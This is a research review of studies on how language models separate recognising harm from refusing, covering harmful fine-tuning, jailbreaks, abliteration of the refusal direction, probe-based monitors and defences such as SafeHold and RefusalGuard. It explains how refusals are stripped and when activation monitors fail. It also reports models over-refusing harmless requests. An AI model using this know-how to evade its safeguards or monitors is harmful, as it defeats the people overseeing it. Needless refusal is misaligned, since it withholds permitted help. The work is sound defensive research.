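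This is evidence for disconnection, measured at a better position for detecting harm than the final token. The measurement is coarse, though, because an activation can move a long way and still lie closer to the same cluster. A detector with a fixed threshold could therefore fail even if no request changed clusters. The finding does not conflict with Kabir and Tiganj's results, since their models may have misjudged requests because of a general loss of ability.

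The project page also lists the models' beliefs about refusal among the things that fine-tuning barely changed. In the original models, activations at the last prompt token clustered by whether the model would refuse. If harmful requests still fall into the "refuse" cluster after the attack but the model answers them, the cluster no longer predicts behaviour, and the attack must have changed how later computation uses the signal. Leong and colleagues' identity-shifted copy of Llama 2 is consistent with this explanation, because its late layers favoured compliance although probes could still read the signal.

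Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varies from one category of risk to another, while the refusal direction is more consistent. They suggest, but have not tested, that this may help explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to misbehave in one narrow area starts to misbehave in many others. If fine-tuning on one category weakened a refusal signal shared by all of them, the model would refuse less in every category, but it might still recognize particular harms.

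The same variation complicates detection, because a direction averaged over several categories may work well for some of them and poorly for others. This problem affects *Latent Guard*, the detector Zhao and colleagues built from the harm signal, and any similar monitor.

Lee and colleagues found that most of the harm signal predates safety training, but later training seems to make it more influential. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a LessWrong post about a family of open models, reports that directions taken from late in pre-training steered the finished chat model only modestly, while those taken after post-training had begun worked much better.

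### Recognising harm while writing it

A model may miss the harm in a request and still have another chance to recognise it, because it processes its own answer as it writes. *HARC*, a study from July 2026, looked for this second signal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers averaged the residual stream over the first 32 tokens of an answer and computed two new directions:

harm while answering = (mean over harmful answers) − (mean over harmless answers)

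refusal while answering = (mean over refusals) − (mean over harmful answers)

The refusals and harmful answers respond to the same requests, so the topic of the request should largely cancel out of the refusal direction. The harm direction may reflect subject as well as harmfulness, because the harmful and harmless answers differ in both.

The researchers then examined three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. All three succeeded, but they affected the harm and refusal signals at the end of the prompt differently. One kind suppressed the refusal signal and left the harm signal strong. Another suppressed the harm signal while the refusal signal was active. A third suppressed both, so these prompts looked much like harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues had already found the first pattern in some jailbreaks, where the measure of refusal turned negative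 while the measure of harm stayed high.

The harm signal returned once the model began to answer. For two of the three kinds of jailbreak, the activations during the answer resembled those for ordinary harmful answers. For the third, the signal was weaker but still distinguishable from that of harmless answers. The refusal signal also became active during the answer, but the model kept answering. *HARC* attributes this to timing, because the model had already committed to complying by then. A refusal signal at the end of the prompt did not guarantee a refusal either, since jailbreaks that suppressed only the harm signal still worked.

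These results suggest that a monitor should check the answer as well as the prompt. They don't show that the model understands the harm in what it is writing, because the signal may reflect only the subject. The prompt-side directions may likewise reflect wording rather than harm. The researchers took their harmful prompts from AdvBench and their harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations, and Lee and colleagues had shown that wording alone can easily separate such mismatched sources.

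The harm and refusal directions in the answer separate at the same depth as those in the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, all four directions lie close together around layer 12. At layer 27, both harm directions are nearly at right angles to the refusal directions, while the two harm directions still resemble each other, as do the two refusal directions. The same four-direction structure appears in five model families. Because the directions lie close together at layer 12, a probe for harm there may also pick up refusal, which is a reason to check any probe on requests that the model gets wrong.

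The study goes on to train models so that both signals become active on harmful prompts. Let p_harm be the cosine between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the corresponding cosine for refusal at the last prompt token. The penalty on a harmful prompt is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is a target level that both cosines should reach. On harmless prompts the training penalises either cosine for rising above zero, and it applies similar penalties during the answer. Averaged over four jailbreak methods, the attack success rate fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama and 4.75 in Qwen, and the Llama model also refused fewer harmless requests than before.

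The improvement is large enough that the gap between the two signals plausibly contributed to the jailbreaks' success. But the formula only requires both signals to be present and has no term that makes one depend on the other. The training also included ordinary examples of refusals, which could account for part of the gain. *HARC* assumes that attackers can change only their prompts. Its experiments do not show whether the recognition of harm during the answer, or the new link to refusal, would survive fine-tuning by an attacker.

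### Separate directions and separate pathways

A model can have two directions at nearly right angles without having two independent mechanisms. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) make a strong claim of independence, proposing that recognition and refusal operate in distinct subspaces. But in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) caution that directions at right angles can still influence each other when researchers intervene on them. Later layers can combine whatever earlier layers have written to the residual stream. In Zhao and colleagues' steering experiment, for example, adding the harmfulness direction made the models refuse even though it barely overlapped with the refusal direction.

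A study of a defence suggests that training can also change how judging harm and deciding to refuse are linked. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Mistral-7B, a base model from 2023. One received ordinary fine-tuning on general conversations. The other received R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which trains a model to refuse a pool of attack prompts and keeps updating the pool as the model changes. "Adversarial" fine-tuning is therefore a defence here, whereas in Zhao and colleagues' paper it was the attack.

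Lan and colleagues tested both copies with a fixed set of attacks and with safe prompts from XSTest that resemble unsafe ones. For each copy, the reference point is the earliest stage at which it refused reliably.

| Training step | Attacks that succeed, R2D2 | Attacks that succeed, ordinary | Safe prompts refused, R2D2 | Safe prompts refused, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0% | 64.0% | 100% | 28.4% |
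| 50 | 0% | 50.5% | 100% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 0% | 57.0% | 100% | 8.0% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 58.8% | 66.4% | 7.6% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 57.8% | 22.8% | 7.6% |

Early in training, the R2D2 model resisted every attack because it refused everything. At step 50, it gave no useful answer to any of 60 harmless test prompts. As it became more useful, attacks began to succeed again, and tests with a fixed set of attacks underestimated how often. When Lan and colleagues generated new attacks for each stage, up to 41.5% succeeded at step 250 and 61.3% at step 500.

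The direction that best controlled refusal stayed in a late layer until step 100 and then moved to an early one. Intervening on a small set of such directions could restore refusals in the later stages, but it also made the model refuse more safe prompts and give less useful answers. The directions rotated more in the ordinary copy than in the R2D2 copy, even though the ordinary copy was much easier to attack, so the angle of rotation alone is a poor measure of safety.

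This experiment could not test the separation that Zhao and colleagues reported, because Lan and colleagues looked for directions only on the template tokens after the instruction. They acknowledge that the difference between harmful and safe prompts at those positions may mix harmfulness with refusal. In a later version of the work, they therefore measure harmfulness and refusal separately and track how closely the two are coupled. In existing chat models, the two directions were nearly at right angles, and intervening on refusal made attacks succeed more often than intervening on harmfulness alone.

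In the R2D2 model, coupling was high early in training, when the model refused everything, and fell as it became more useful and easier to attack. The ordinary copy also ended up with low coupling but was far less robust than R2D2, so models with weak coupling can have quite different levels of safety. *HARC*'s training avoided indiscriminate refusal by penalising both signals on harmless prompts.

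The later version also states that its interventions do not establish independent pathways for harmfulness and refusal. Its results are compatible with two signals that point in different directions but depend partly on the same computation. An attack on refusal could then also damage harm recognition, even if the two directions were at right angles before the attack. Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned models show that this need not happen, but a different or longer attack could alter the shared computation.

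## Later models trained on harmful examples: harm still readable, refusal lost

Zhao and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning barely changed how models represent a request's harmfulness, but they measured only which cluster a request fell into. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Miaoqing Tian and colleagues, November 2026) used a finer measure, probing every layer of models used for writing code before and after harmful fine-tuning. Those models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far smaller than today's leading systems.

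### Probes trained after the attack

Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B on 300 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models then fulfilled 98.5%, 97.0% and 97.5% of the cybersecurity requests in HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests.

The probes used activations at the final prompt token from 300 harmful and 300 benign requests about cybersecurity. One set of probes was trained on each original model and another on its attacked copy, and every probe was tested on requests left out of its training. The AUC curves before and after the attack nearly coincided, and in the late layers of all three attacked models the AUC stayed above 0.97.

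Tian and colleagues trained new probes for each copy, so they caution that their result shows only that a linear probe can still find information about harm, not that the original safety mechanism is intact.

An AUC this close to 1.0 also leaves little room to detect a partial loss. The experiment had no text-only classifier for comparison, so it is unclear how well wording alone would have separated the requests. Although the attacked models almost never refused, the probes may have picked up a leftover refusal signal that no longer controlled the answer, since Zhao and colleagues found such a signal at the same token.

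The study also reports that the attack lowered the activity of 44% to 55% of the neurons associated with harmful requests. This is weak evidence of suppression, because random changes would lower the activity of about half of them.

The attacked models could still refuse requests. Across five models, they fulfilled 95% of malicious-code requests on average, yet they refused 59% of the harmless XSTest prompts, which only sound dangerous. The original models had refused 4% of those prompts. Tian and colleagues do not explain the increase. The attacked models' refusals may no longer have depended on whether a request was harmful, but the tests also differ, since one consists of requests for code and the other mostly of ordinary questions.

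Harmful training examples on general topics, rather than code, also removed Qwen2.5-Coder's refusals of malicious-code requests. A company that offers fine-tuning therefore can't tell from the subject of a customer's data which safeguards are at risk.

### Refusals that turn harmful midway

A model that starts to refuse may still go on to give a harmful answer. Tian and colleagues first confirmed that the opening of a response affects whether an attack succeeds. When they steered Qwen2.5-Coder away from refusal openings, the attack success rate on 30 requests rose from about 10% to 63%.

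They then gave 110 HarmBench requests to a copy of the same model that they had trained on a different harmful dataset. They grouped the requests by the probability that the model would open with a refusal, and counted the answers that began as refusals and then turned harmful.

| Probability of opening with a refusal | Requests | Refusals that turned harmful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.6 | 10 | 9 | 90% |
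| 0.6–0.9 | 68 | 52 | 76% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 32 | 22 | 69% |

Of the 110 answers, 83 turned harmful. The share falls slightly as the refusal probability rises, but the groups are small enough that this could be chance.

This copy still strongly favoured refusal openings, with a probability of at least 0.6 on 100 of the 110 requests. In the copy trained on general harmful examples, the average probability of opening with a refusal had fallen from 0.86 to 0.05 on another set of harmful requests. Both copies gave harmful answers, but the first usually began a refusal itself and then abandoned it. Leong and colleagues had already found that attacked Llama 2 models often abandon a refusal supplied to them.

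The high probe scores come from models trained on other data, so they do not show whether this copy still recognised harm when it abandoned a refusal.

### SafeHold, a defence during training

Tian and colleagues designed a defence called SafeHold to protect both the opening and the rest of a refusal. It is meant for a company that fine-tunes its own model on data from customers it does not trust. The company chooses eight harmful prompts in advance and writes one complete refusal to go with all of them. At every training step, the model minimises

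L = L_data + a · L_opening + b · L_refusal

where L_data is the ordinary loss on the customer's data. L_opening measures how far the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer have moved from the original model's on the eight prompts. L_refusal is high when the model finds any part of the written refusal improbable. The constants a and b set the strength of each safeguard.

Across five models and three benchmarks of malicious-code requests, SafeHold lowered the average attack success rate from 95% to 23%. The best of five competing defences lowered it to 47%. The original models had averaged 52%, so the models defended with SafeHold were safer than the originals. They also wrote correct code more often and refused only 2.7% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

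When Tian and colleagues kept the L_opening term but trained only the first refusal token, the attack success rate was 62%. Training the whole refusal as well lowered it to 23%. But these comparisons used a single random seed, and the results were sensitive to the settings. For one model, the attack success rate was 35% at the chosen value of b, 70% at half that value and 59% at double it.

SafeHold works only if the defender controls the training. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can fine-tune it without the extra terms.

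### How the refusal directions move

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, tracked the refusal directions while a model learned to comply. They fine-tuned several models on only ten harmful examples. With a standard fine-tuning method, the attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B rose to 69–75% on three benchmarks.

Their analysis treats refusal as depending on several directions, four in the detailed results, instead of one. Let h be the activation for a harmful prompt and P the projection that keeps only the part of a vector lying within the span of those directions. Asif and Amiri track four quantities:

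magnitude = |P h|

alignment = |P h| / |h|

drift = 1 − (average cosine of the angles between the old and new sets of directions)

interference = |P Δh| / |Δh|

Magnitude is the strength of the activation within the original refusal directions, and alignment is that strength relative to the activation's full length. Drift compares the original refusal directions with those found again in the trained model. A drift of 0 means the two sets span the same space, and a drift of 1 means they are at right angles. Interference is the share of Δh that lies within the refusal directions, where Δh is the change that a training step would make to the activation.

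They also trained the model with RefusalGuard, a defence that learns small edits to the activations and penalises any part of an edit that falls within the original refusal directions. The table compares this with training that uses the same kind of edits without the penalty. The internal measures are for layer 16 of 32, where the damage was greatest.

| Measure in Llama-3.1-8B | Before training | After, without the penalty | After, with RefusalGuard |
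|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude (scaled) | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Alignment | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Drift | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Interference | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Attack success rate | 7% | 41% | 12% |

Without the penalty, magnitude and alignment both fell by about a third, so the activations kept roughly their full length but turned away from the refusal directions. The directions themselves drifted by 0.31, which corresponds to an average cosine of 0.69, or an angle of about 46 degrees. The refusal signal had been spread almost evenly over the four directions, but after training nearly half of what remained lay along one.

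An alignment value of 0.91 means that four directions out of 4,096 hold about 83% of the activation's squared length. That is a surprisingly large share for refusal alone, and much of it may be common to all prompts. Asif and Amiri report these measures for harmful prompts, so the fall in alignment could partly reflect a shift that also affected harmless prompts.

### Frozen and refit measurements of the same attack

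The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Tian and colleagues found the harm signal almost untouched using refit probes, which can find a new direction in the attacked model. Asif and Amiri found the internal structure of refusal badly damaged, but their magnitude and alignment measures hold the original directions fixed, as a frozen probe does. Harmful and harmless requests can remain far apart in a model whose activations no longer follow its original refusal directions.

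A further measurement by Tian and colleagues connects the two results. After the attack, the harmfulness direction had turned by 69 degrees in Llama-3.1-8B and by 72 degrees in Llama-3.2-3B. Both models still distinguished harmful from harmless inputs, but along a different direction than before.

By the formula for overlapping clouds, turns of this size would lower a frozen probe's AUC from 0.97 to between 0.72 and 0.75. Neither study tested this. The real loss is probably smaller, because Lee and colleagues' frozen probes stayed above 0.8 on Llama-3.1-8B after a different harmful training run.

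The written answers also contain signs that the model recognizes harmful requests. Asif and Amiri scored how far each answer acknowledged that the request was harmful or inappropriate. The Llama model trained on ten harmful examples averaged about 0.89 out of 1 even though roughly 70% of the attacks succeeded, so many of its harmful answers must have included some acknowledgement. This fits the idea that training disconnects recognition of harm from refusal, although a stock warning at the start of an answer might earn a high score by itself.

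### Why training moves models this way

One explanation is that fine-tuning moves a model back towards its state before safety training. Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, propose that the long early stages of training shape a model's behaviour deeply and safety training shifts it only slightly, so later training tends to undo that shift, even when the data are harmless.

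To test this, they defined a "reversion direction" in activation space, which points from the safety-trained model back towards a stand-in for its earlier behaviour. They fine-tuned on harmless data and measured the cosine between this direction and the change in the model's activations. The cosine was 0.43 after one update and 0.65 by the twentieth. A cosine of 0.65 means that about 42% of the change's squared length lay along this direction.

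All 24 of their measurements exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions. This is weak evidence, because two random directions in such a large space are almost always nearly perpendicular, whereas real changes to a model tend to share directions. Poppi and Lukas got better evidence by blocking movement along the reversion direction, which reduced harmful behaviour after 100 steps from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss on the task being trained. The direction therefore seems to cause part of the damage, though much of it remained when they blocked that movement. Poppi and Lukas don't claim it is the only direction relevant to safety.

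Reversion would explain why harm stays readable after refusal is lost, since most of the harm signal predates safety training. But it can't fully explain the effects of harmful fine-tuning, because the attacked Llama 2 copies were worse than a base model at continuing a refusal.

If harmless training changes a model only slightly, a small correction should reverse the change. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports this result for two model families. Ten safety examples reduced the attack success rate to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting the answer with a refusal phrase also helped substantially, without any retraining. According to the paper, the model must therefore have kept its knowledge about safety, because a fixed phrase adds none. That inference is weak, because a refusal phrase also works on base models, and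 the repair with ten examples is better evidence that the knowledge remained.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical account that concerns weights instead of activations. They start from how sensitive a model's safe answers are to changes in its weights. For a small change Δ, the loss of safe behaviour is approximately

loss ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ

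where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how strongly the probabilities of the answers respond to each combination of weight changes. In the models that they examined, a few directions accounted for most of this sensitivity. Moving the weights along those directions damages safety quickly, and moving them along most others does little.

Training on harmful examples moves the weights directly along the sensitive directions. The distance they move is proportional to the training time t, so the damage grows with t².

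Harmless data should be safe by the same reasoning, because their first push is almost at right angles to the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues argue that the path then bends. After a short time t, the weights have moved by

Δ(t) ≈ −t g + ½ t² c

where g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and c describes how the path curves as the gradient changes along the way. If g has no part in the sensitive directions but c does, the movement into them grows with t². Putting this into the formula for the loss gives damage that grows with t⁴. Doubling the training time then multiplies the damage by 16, compared with 4 for harmful examples. This might explain why safety sometimes seems to hold for a while during harmless fine-tuning and then fail suddenly.

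Springer and colleagues call the collapse inevitable, but only for models and tasks that meet their conditions, and only early in training. Their experiments confirm that a few directions dominate the sensitivity, and show that when training updates all the weights, changes that overlap more with those directions usually do more harm. The overlap did not clearly predict harm under LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common method that saves computing resources by training small added matrices instead of the original weights. They did not measure the curvature that produces the t⁴ law, because calculating it for models of this size takes too much computation.

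*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* links curvature to reversion, though only in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The researchers fine-tuned the model, resumed training on its original pre-training data, and split the resulting loss of fine-tuned behaviour into a part due to slope and a part due to curvature. The curvature was concentrated along the direction in which the model reverted. Curvature also mattered more when fine-tuning examples made up a larger share of the earlier training mix.

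### The dispute over a safety subspace

RefusalGuard and the theory of alignment collapse both assume that a small set of directions, or subspace, is especially important for safety. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) searched five small and mid-sized Llama and Qwen models for a subspace that affects safety and little else, and found none.

They first subtracted each base model's weights from those of its chat version and identified the directions in which the weights had changed most. Then they fine-tuned the chat models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and measured how much of each new weight change Δ lay in those directions:

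energy kept = |P Δ|² / |Δ|²

Here P projects onto the chosen directions. Harmful training put no more energy into these directions than mathematics training did, and neither put more energy into them than into random directions. The part of the update in the chosen directions affected behaviour more than an equally large part in random ones, but it raised mathematical accuracy as well as harmfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions make any kind of training effective and are not specific to safety.

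They also tried to remove the harmful part of a fine-tuning update. They trained models on mathematics problems mixed with some harmful examples, which raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 61% to 73% and its harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a five-point scale. Deleting the part of the update that lay in the chosen directions reduced both increases together. If harmfulness had its own subspace there, it should have fallen faster than accuracy.

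These findings give good reason to doubt defences that filter weight changes in this way. They are weaker evidence that no safety subspace exists, because the difference between a base model and its chat version reflects everything the model learned about following instructions, not only safety. The largest changes may not be the ones that produce refusals. The harmful training also had only a modest effect on the Qwen models, so there was little harmfulness to trace.

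In a second set of tests, Ponkshe and colleagues compared whole subspaces. They took the directions that held most of the energy in one set of weight changes or activations, did the same for another set, and measured the overlap from 0 (the subspaces are at right angles) to 1 (one contains the other). Weight changes from harmful training overlapped most with those from mathematics training. Activations for two collections of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with activations for mathematics prompts.

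The activation result can be consistent with the AUC of 0.97 that Tian and colleagues found, because overlap and separability are different properties. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the harmless points lie around (−2, 0) and the harmful ones around (2, 0). Both groups have 90% of their energy along the horizontal axis, so their main subspaces are identical and the overlap is 1. A probe along that axis still separates the groups perfectly, because they lie at opposite ends of it. The two studies also used activations from different tokens, since Ponkshe and colleagues recorded them at the last generated token instead of the last prompt token.

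| Study | What it examined | How it chose the directions | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ponkshe and colleagues | Weights and activations | Largest changes or most energy | Shared by harmful and useful behaviour |
| Springer and colleagues | Weights | Greatest effect on safe answers | Harmful updates usually overlap with them more, except under LoRA |
| Asif and Amiri | Activations | Control over refusal | Activations leave them during harmful training |
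| Tian and colleagues | Activations | Best separation of harmful from harmless requests | Separation survives the attack |

Most of these findings are compatible. Safe answers can be highly sensitive to certain weight directions even if mathematical ability also depends on them. Springer and colleagues did not test whether other abilities depend on those directions.

The studies conflict more directly over whether a defence can protect safety without an equal loss of usefulness. Ponkshe and colleagues found that usefulness fell along with harmfulness. But when Asif and Amiri varied the strength of their penalty on Llama-3.1-8B, a moderate penalty cut the attack success rate from 41% to 12% and lowered the usefulness score only from 0.781 to 0.772. The loss of usefulness was larger in their main test with ten harmful examples, where accuracy on GSM8K was 67% with RefusalGuard and 76% with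 standard fine-tuning.

The choice of directions may explain the difference, since Asif and Amiri selected theirs for their connection to refusal and protected them throughout training, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues selected theirs by size and filtered the weights afterwards. Penalising a random subspace of the same size would show whether the refusal directions are special or whether any limit on training would have helped. A more direct test of separability in the weights is to remove those that produce harmful answers and see which other abilities the model loses.

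## Abliteration: removing the refusal direction

Harmful fine-tuning changes many weights, so researchers have to work out afterwards which changes mattered. Abliteration makes one known change, and researchers can predict much of its effect on harm recognition with simple geometry. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. All are now several generations old.

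### Two tests of one direction

Arditi and colleagues chose one direction for each model and removed it from the activations while the model answered 100 harmful requests. The models normally refused nearly all of these requests, but without the direction they refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. When the researchers added the direction during 100 harmless requests, the models began to refuse them. Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, answering that the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

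That answer shows that the two tests don't establish whether the direction represents refusal itself or danger, which then leads to a refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could stand for "harm" or "danger". If it does, abliteration would erase harm recognition along with refusal, and a monitor would have little left to detect.

Results from Llama 2 hint that at least some edited models can still recognize harmful content. Llama 2 has a default system prompt, a standing instruction that asks for safe answers. Adding this prompt lowered the attack success rate from 79.9% to 22.6% for the edited 7B model and from 62.9% to 4.4% for the 70B model. The models could hardly have followed an instruction to avoid harmful answers if they could no longer tell which answers were harmful. But the edited Qwen models complied with harmful requests about as often with their much shorter system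 prompt as without it, and further tests suggested that the wording of the prompts did not fully explain why the two model families differed.

The edit did little damage to general ability. In the largest model of each family, scores on GSM8K and two tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that many TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which models often refuse to discuss.

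The same side effect appears in more recent work. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) used abliteration to stop a Llama model from refusing legitimate legal work. Scores on three general benchmarks changed by at most one point, but the TruthfulQA score fell by 7.1 points. The edited model no longer refused any safe XSTest prompts, while the attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 14.5% to 55.5%. The edited model's summaries of criminal cases sometimes included crucial details of the offence that the original model had left out.

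### What the subtraction leaves

How much of the harm signal abliteration removes depends on the angle between harmfulness and refusal. Let h be the harmfulness direction and r the refusal direction, both scaled to length one, and let c be the cosine between them. The edit subtracts the part of h that lies along r:

h′ = h − c r

By Pythagoras' theorem, the remaining part has length

|h′| = √(1 − c²)

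The table applies this to two equal, round clouds of harmful and harmless activations. Their centres are three standard deviations apart along h, so a probe starts with an AUC of 0.983.

| Cosine c | Angle | Share of h that remains | AUC after the subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 84° | 0.995 | 0.983 |
| 0.39 | 67° | 0.92 | 0.975 |
| 0.70 | 46° | 0.71 | 0.935 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.31 | 0.75 |
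| 1.00 | 0° | 0 | 0.5 |

Removing the refusal direction leaves most of the harm signal intact even when the cosine between the harm and refusal directions is 0.70, and the AUC falls steeply only when the two nearly coincide. In this simple case, a frozen probe ranks the prompts as well as a refit one because the subtraction shortens the harm signal without rotating what is left. The frozen probe's threshold may still need resetting, since the subtraction can shift every prompt's score.

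Most measured cosine similarities between the harmfulness and refusal directions are small. Zhao and colleagues' slides give about 0.1 for Llama 2, and *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* gives 0.16 for GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also reports weak similarity in attacks spread over several messages, though the direction it compares with harmfulness separates successful attacks from failed ones and only partly reflects refusal. The cosine can be larger in some layers, as *HARC* found in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B.

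The result also depends on which prompts define "refusal". *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared other directions with the usual one, which runs from answered harmless requests to refused harmful ones. The usual direction had a cosine similarity of 0.68 with the direction from answered to refused harmful requests, but only 0.39 with the direction from answered to refused harmless requests. A comparison across prompt families gave about 0.10. The usual direction therefore contains something specific to harmful requests, and removing it probably removes some of the harm signal too.

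Abliteration should remove nearly all of the gap between the harmful and harmless averages at the layer and token where researchers compute r. There, r is the difference between the two averages, so c is 1 and removing the r direction merges them. The merger is exact only for the original activations, because the edit also changes earlier layers. A harm signal that survives abliteration is therefore most likely to be found at other layers or tokens, where the gap points in a different direction. An obvious place to look is the last token of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found their harmfulness direction.

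### Refusal removed, moral judgment kept

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Orion Reblitz-Richardson, September 2026) tested how much moral understanding survives abliteration, mainly in OLMo-3-7B. The original model refused 25% of a set of borderline and harmful requests, and the edited model refused none. Probes that distinguish morally loaded text from neutral text were 100% accurate both before and after the edit. On 48 scenarios in which the model had to choose a moral verdict, its accuracy fell from 75% to 73%, a difference of one scenario.

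This is expected from the geometry, because only 0.10 of the refusal direction's length lay within the moral subspace, the set of directions that Reblitz-Richardson derived from three collections of moral texts. Removing the refusal direction therefore leaves every direction in that subspace with at least 0.995 of its length.

The experiment is less conclusive than it appears from the figures. The fall in refusals from 25% to zero is small because the original model already complied with most of the requests. A second set of harmful requests gives better evidence, with refusals falling from 57.5% to zero. The probes' accuracy of 100% can hide a partial loss. Another limitation is that the probes detected moral content in stories and statements, so they do not directly show whether the model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

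Reblitz-Richardson then asked what information the original model used when it refused. The experiment paired 42 harmful requests with closely matched harmless ones and swapped activations between the two, either completely or only along a limited number k of moral directions. The measure was

R(k) = (effect of swapping k moral directions) / (effect of swapping everything)

with the effect taken on the model's internal signal for refusal or for moral judgment.

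| Moral directions swapped | R(k) for moral judgment | R(k) for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Adding more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgment, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions. Swapping a single harm direction had an effect of 0.33 on refusal, at least as large as the effect of swapping all 16 moral directions. Refusal in OLMo-3 seems to depend on a narrow harm signal that lies mostly outside the moral subspace, which would explain why the model can lose its refusals and keep its moral judgment. The evidence for this contrast is weak. In a related comparison, the gap between judgment and refusal was 0.21, with an uncertainty range from −0.07 to 0.39, and Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 pairs would be needed to settle the question.

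In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the edit only reduced refusals from 90% to 47.5%, and accuracy on the 48 scenarios fell from 75% to 60.4%. Removing random directions of the same size left accuracy at about 74.7%, so the loss was specific to the refusal direction. At half strength, the edit already lowered accuracy by 8.3 points, while the model still refused 90% of harmful requests. In the swapping experiment, the moral directions affected refusal about as much as judgment (0.85 and 0.79), which suggests that Llama's refusals draw on broad moral content. The probes for moral content stayed at 100%, so the information was still readable, but the model evidently used it less well in its own verdicts.

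Kabir and Tiganj found that abliteration damaged Qwen2.5-7B's judgment more than Llama-3.1-8B's, so it is too early to treat Llama as the general exception. In Reblitz-Richardson's test, Qwen's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 81.2%, no more than random edits could explain. The two studies edited the models differently and had them judge different things, harmful requests in one and moral scenarios in the other. The effect on a model's judgment seems to depend on the model, the edit and the task, so a monitor that relies on an abliterated model's judgments needs testing on that particular model.

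Some models also lack a single direction that controls refusal. In GPT-OSS-20B, one candidate direction reversed only 4% of refusals and another reversed none. A third direction ended 88% of them, but only by making the model incoherent. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that the newer models resist refusal removal more in some families but not in all.

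### Removing a direction does not prove what a model needs

Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that removing one direction doesn't show whether a model needs the information along it, because the information usually remains after the edit. Researchers often infer that the model needed the information if its behaviour collapses after such an edit, and that it didn't if nothing changes.

For example, suppose a model stores a yes-or-no fact y twice, so that its activation is (y, y), and a probe uses only the first number. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a refit probe can read y perfectly from the second number. If later layers use only the first number, the model's performance gets much worse even though the activation still contains y. If they use only the second, performance does not change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model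 never needed y.

Jiang found this pattern in small models trained on formal tasks, such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones. In 58 of 60 models, removing one probe direction and refitting the probe brought its accuracy back to within 0.02 of the original.

A stronger test removes probe directions one at a time, refitting the probe after each removal, until no linear probe can beat chance or a fixed limit is reached. It then compares the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. On two of the tasks, removing a single direction had lowered the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%, so the information had looked irrelevant. The full test showed that this information was essential. Removing the whole set eliminated 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and model type, while removing random sets of the same size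 eliminated at most 3.9%.

The objection limits what both findings from abliterating OLMo-3 can show. The loss of refusals shows that removing one direction is enough to disrupt refusal, but not that the edit deleted the information behind it. Moral judgment survived the edit, but this does not prove that it is independent of that information, because the model may have used another copy.

Another of Reblitz-Richardson's experiments subtracted the refusal direction from OLMo-3's activations as they left one layer, instead of editing the weights. The refusal rate on 100 harmful requests rose from 62% to 78%, because the model refused 33 that it had previously answered and answered 17 that it had previously refused. The same test with five random directions changed none of its decisions. The refusal direction clearly affected the model's decisions, but the model could still refuse without it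 at that layer.

Jiang's results do not apply directly to refusal, because the models were small, their tasks had nothing to do with safety, and the direction came from a trained probe rather than the difference in means that Arditi and colleagues used. In the two-number example, the difference in means is proportional to (1, 1), so removing that direction removes both copies. At the layer and token where the usual refusal direction was computed, removing it is therefore a more thorough edit than the one Jiang criticises. Elsewhere in the model, where harmful and harmless averages differ along other directions, Jiang's objection applies in full.

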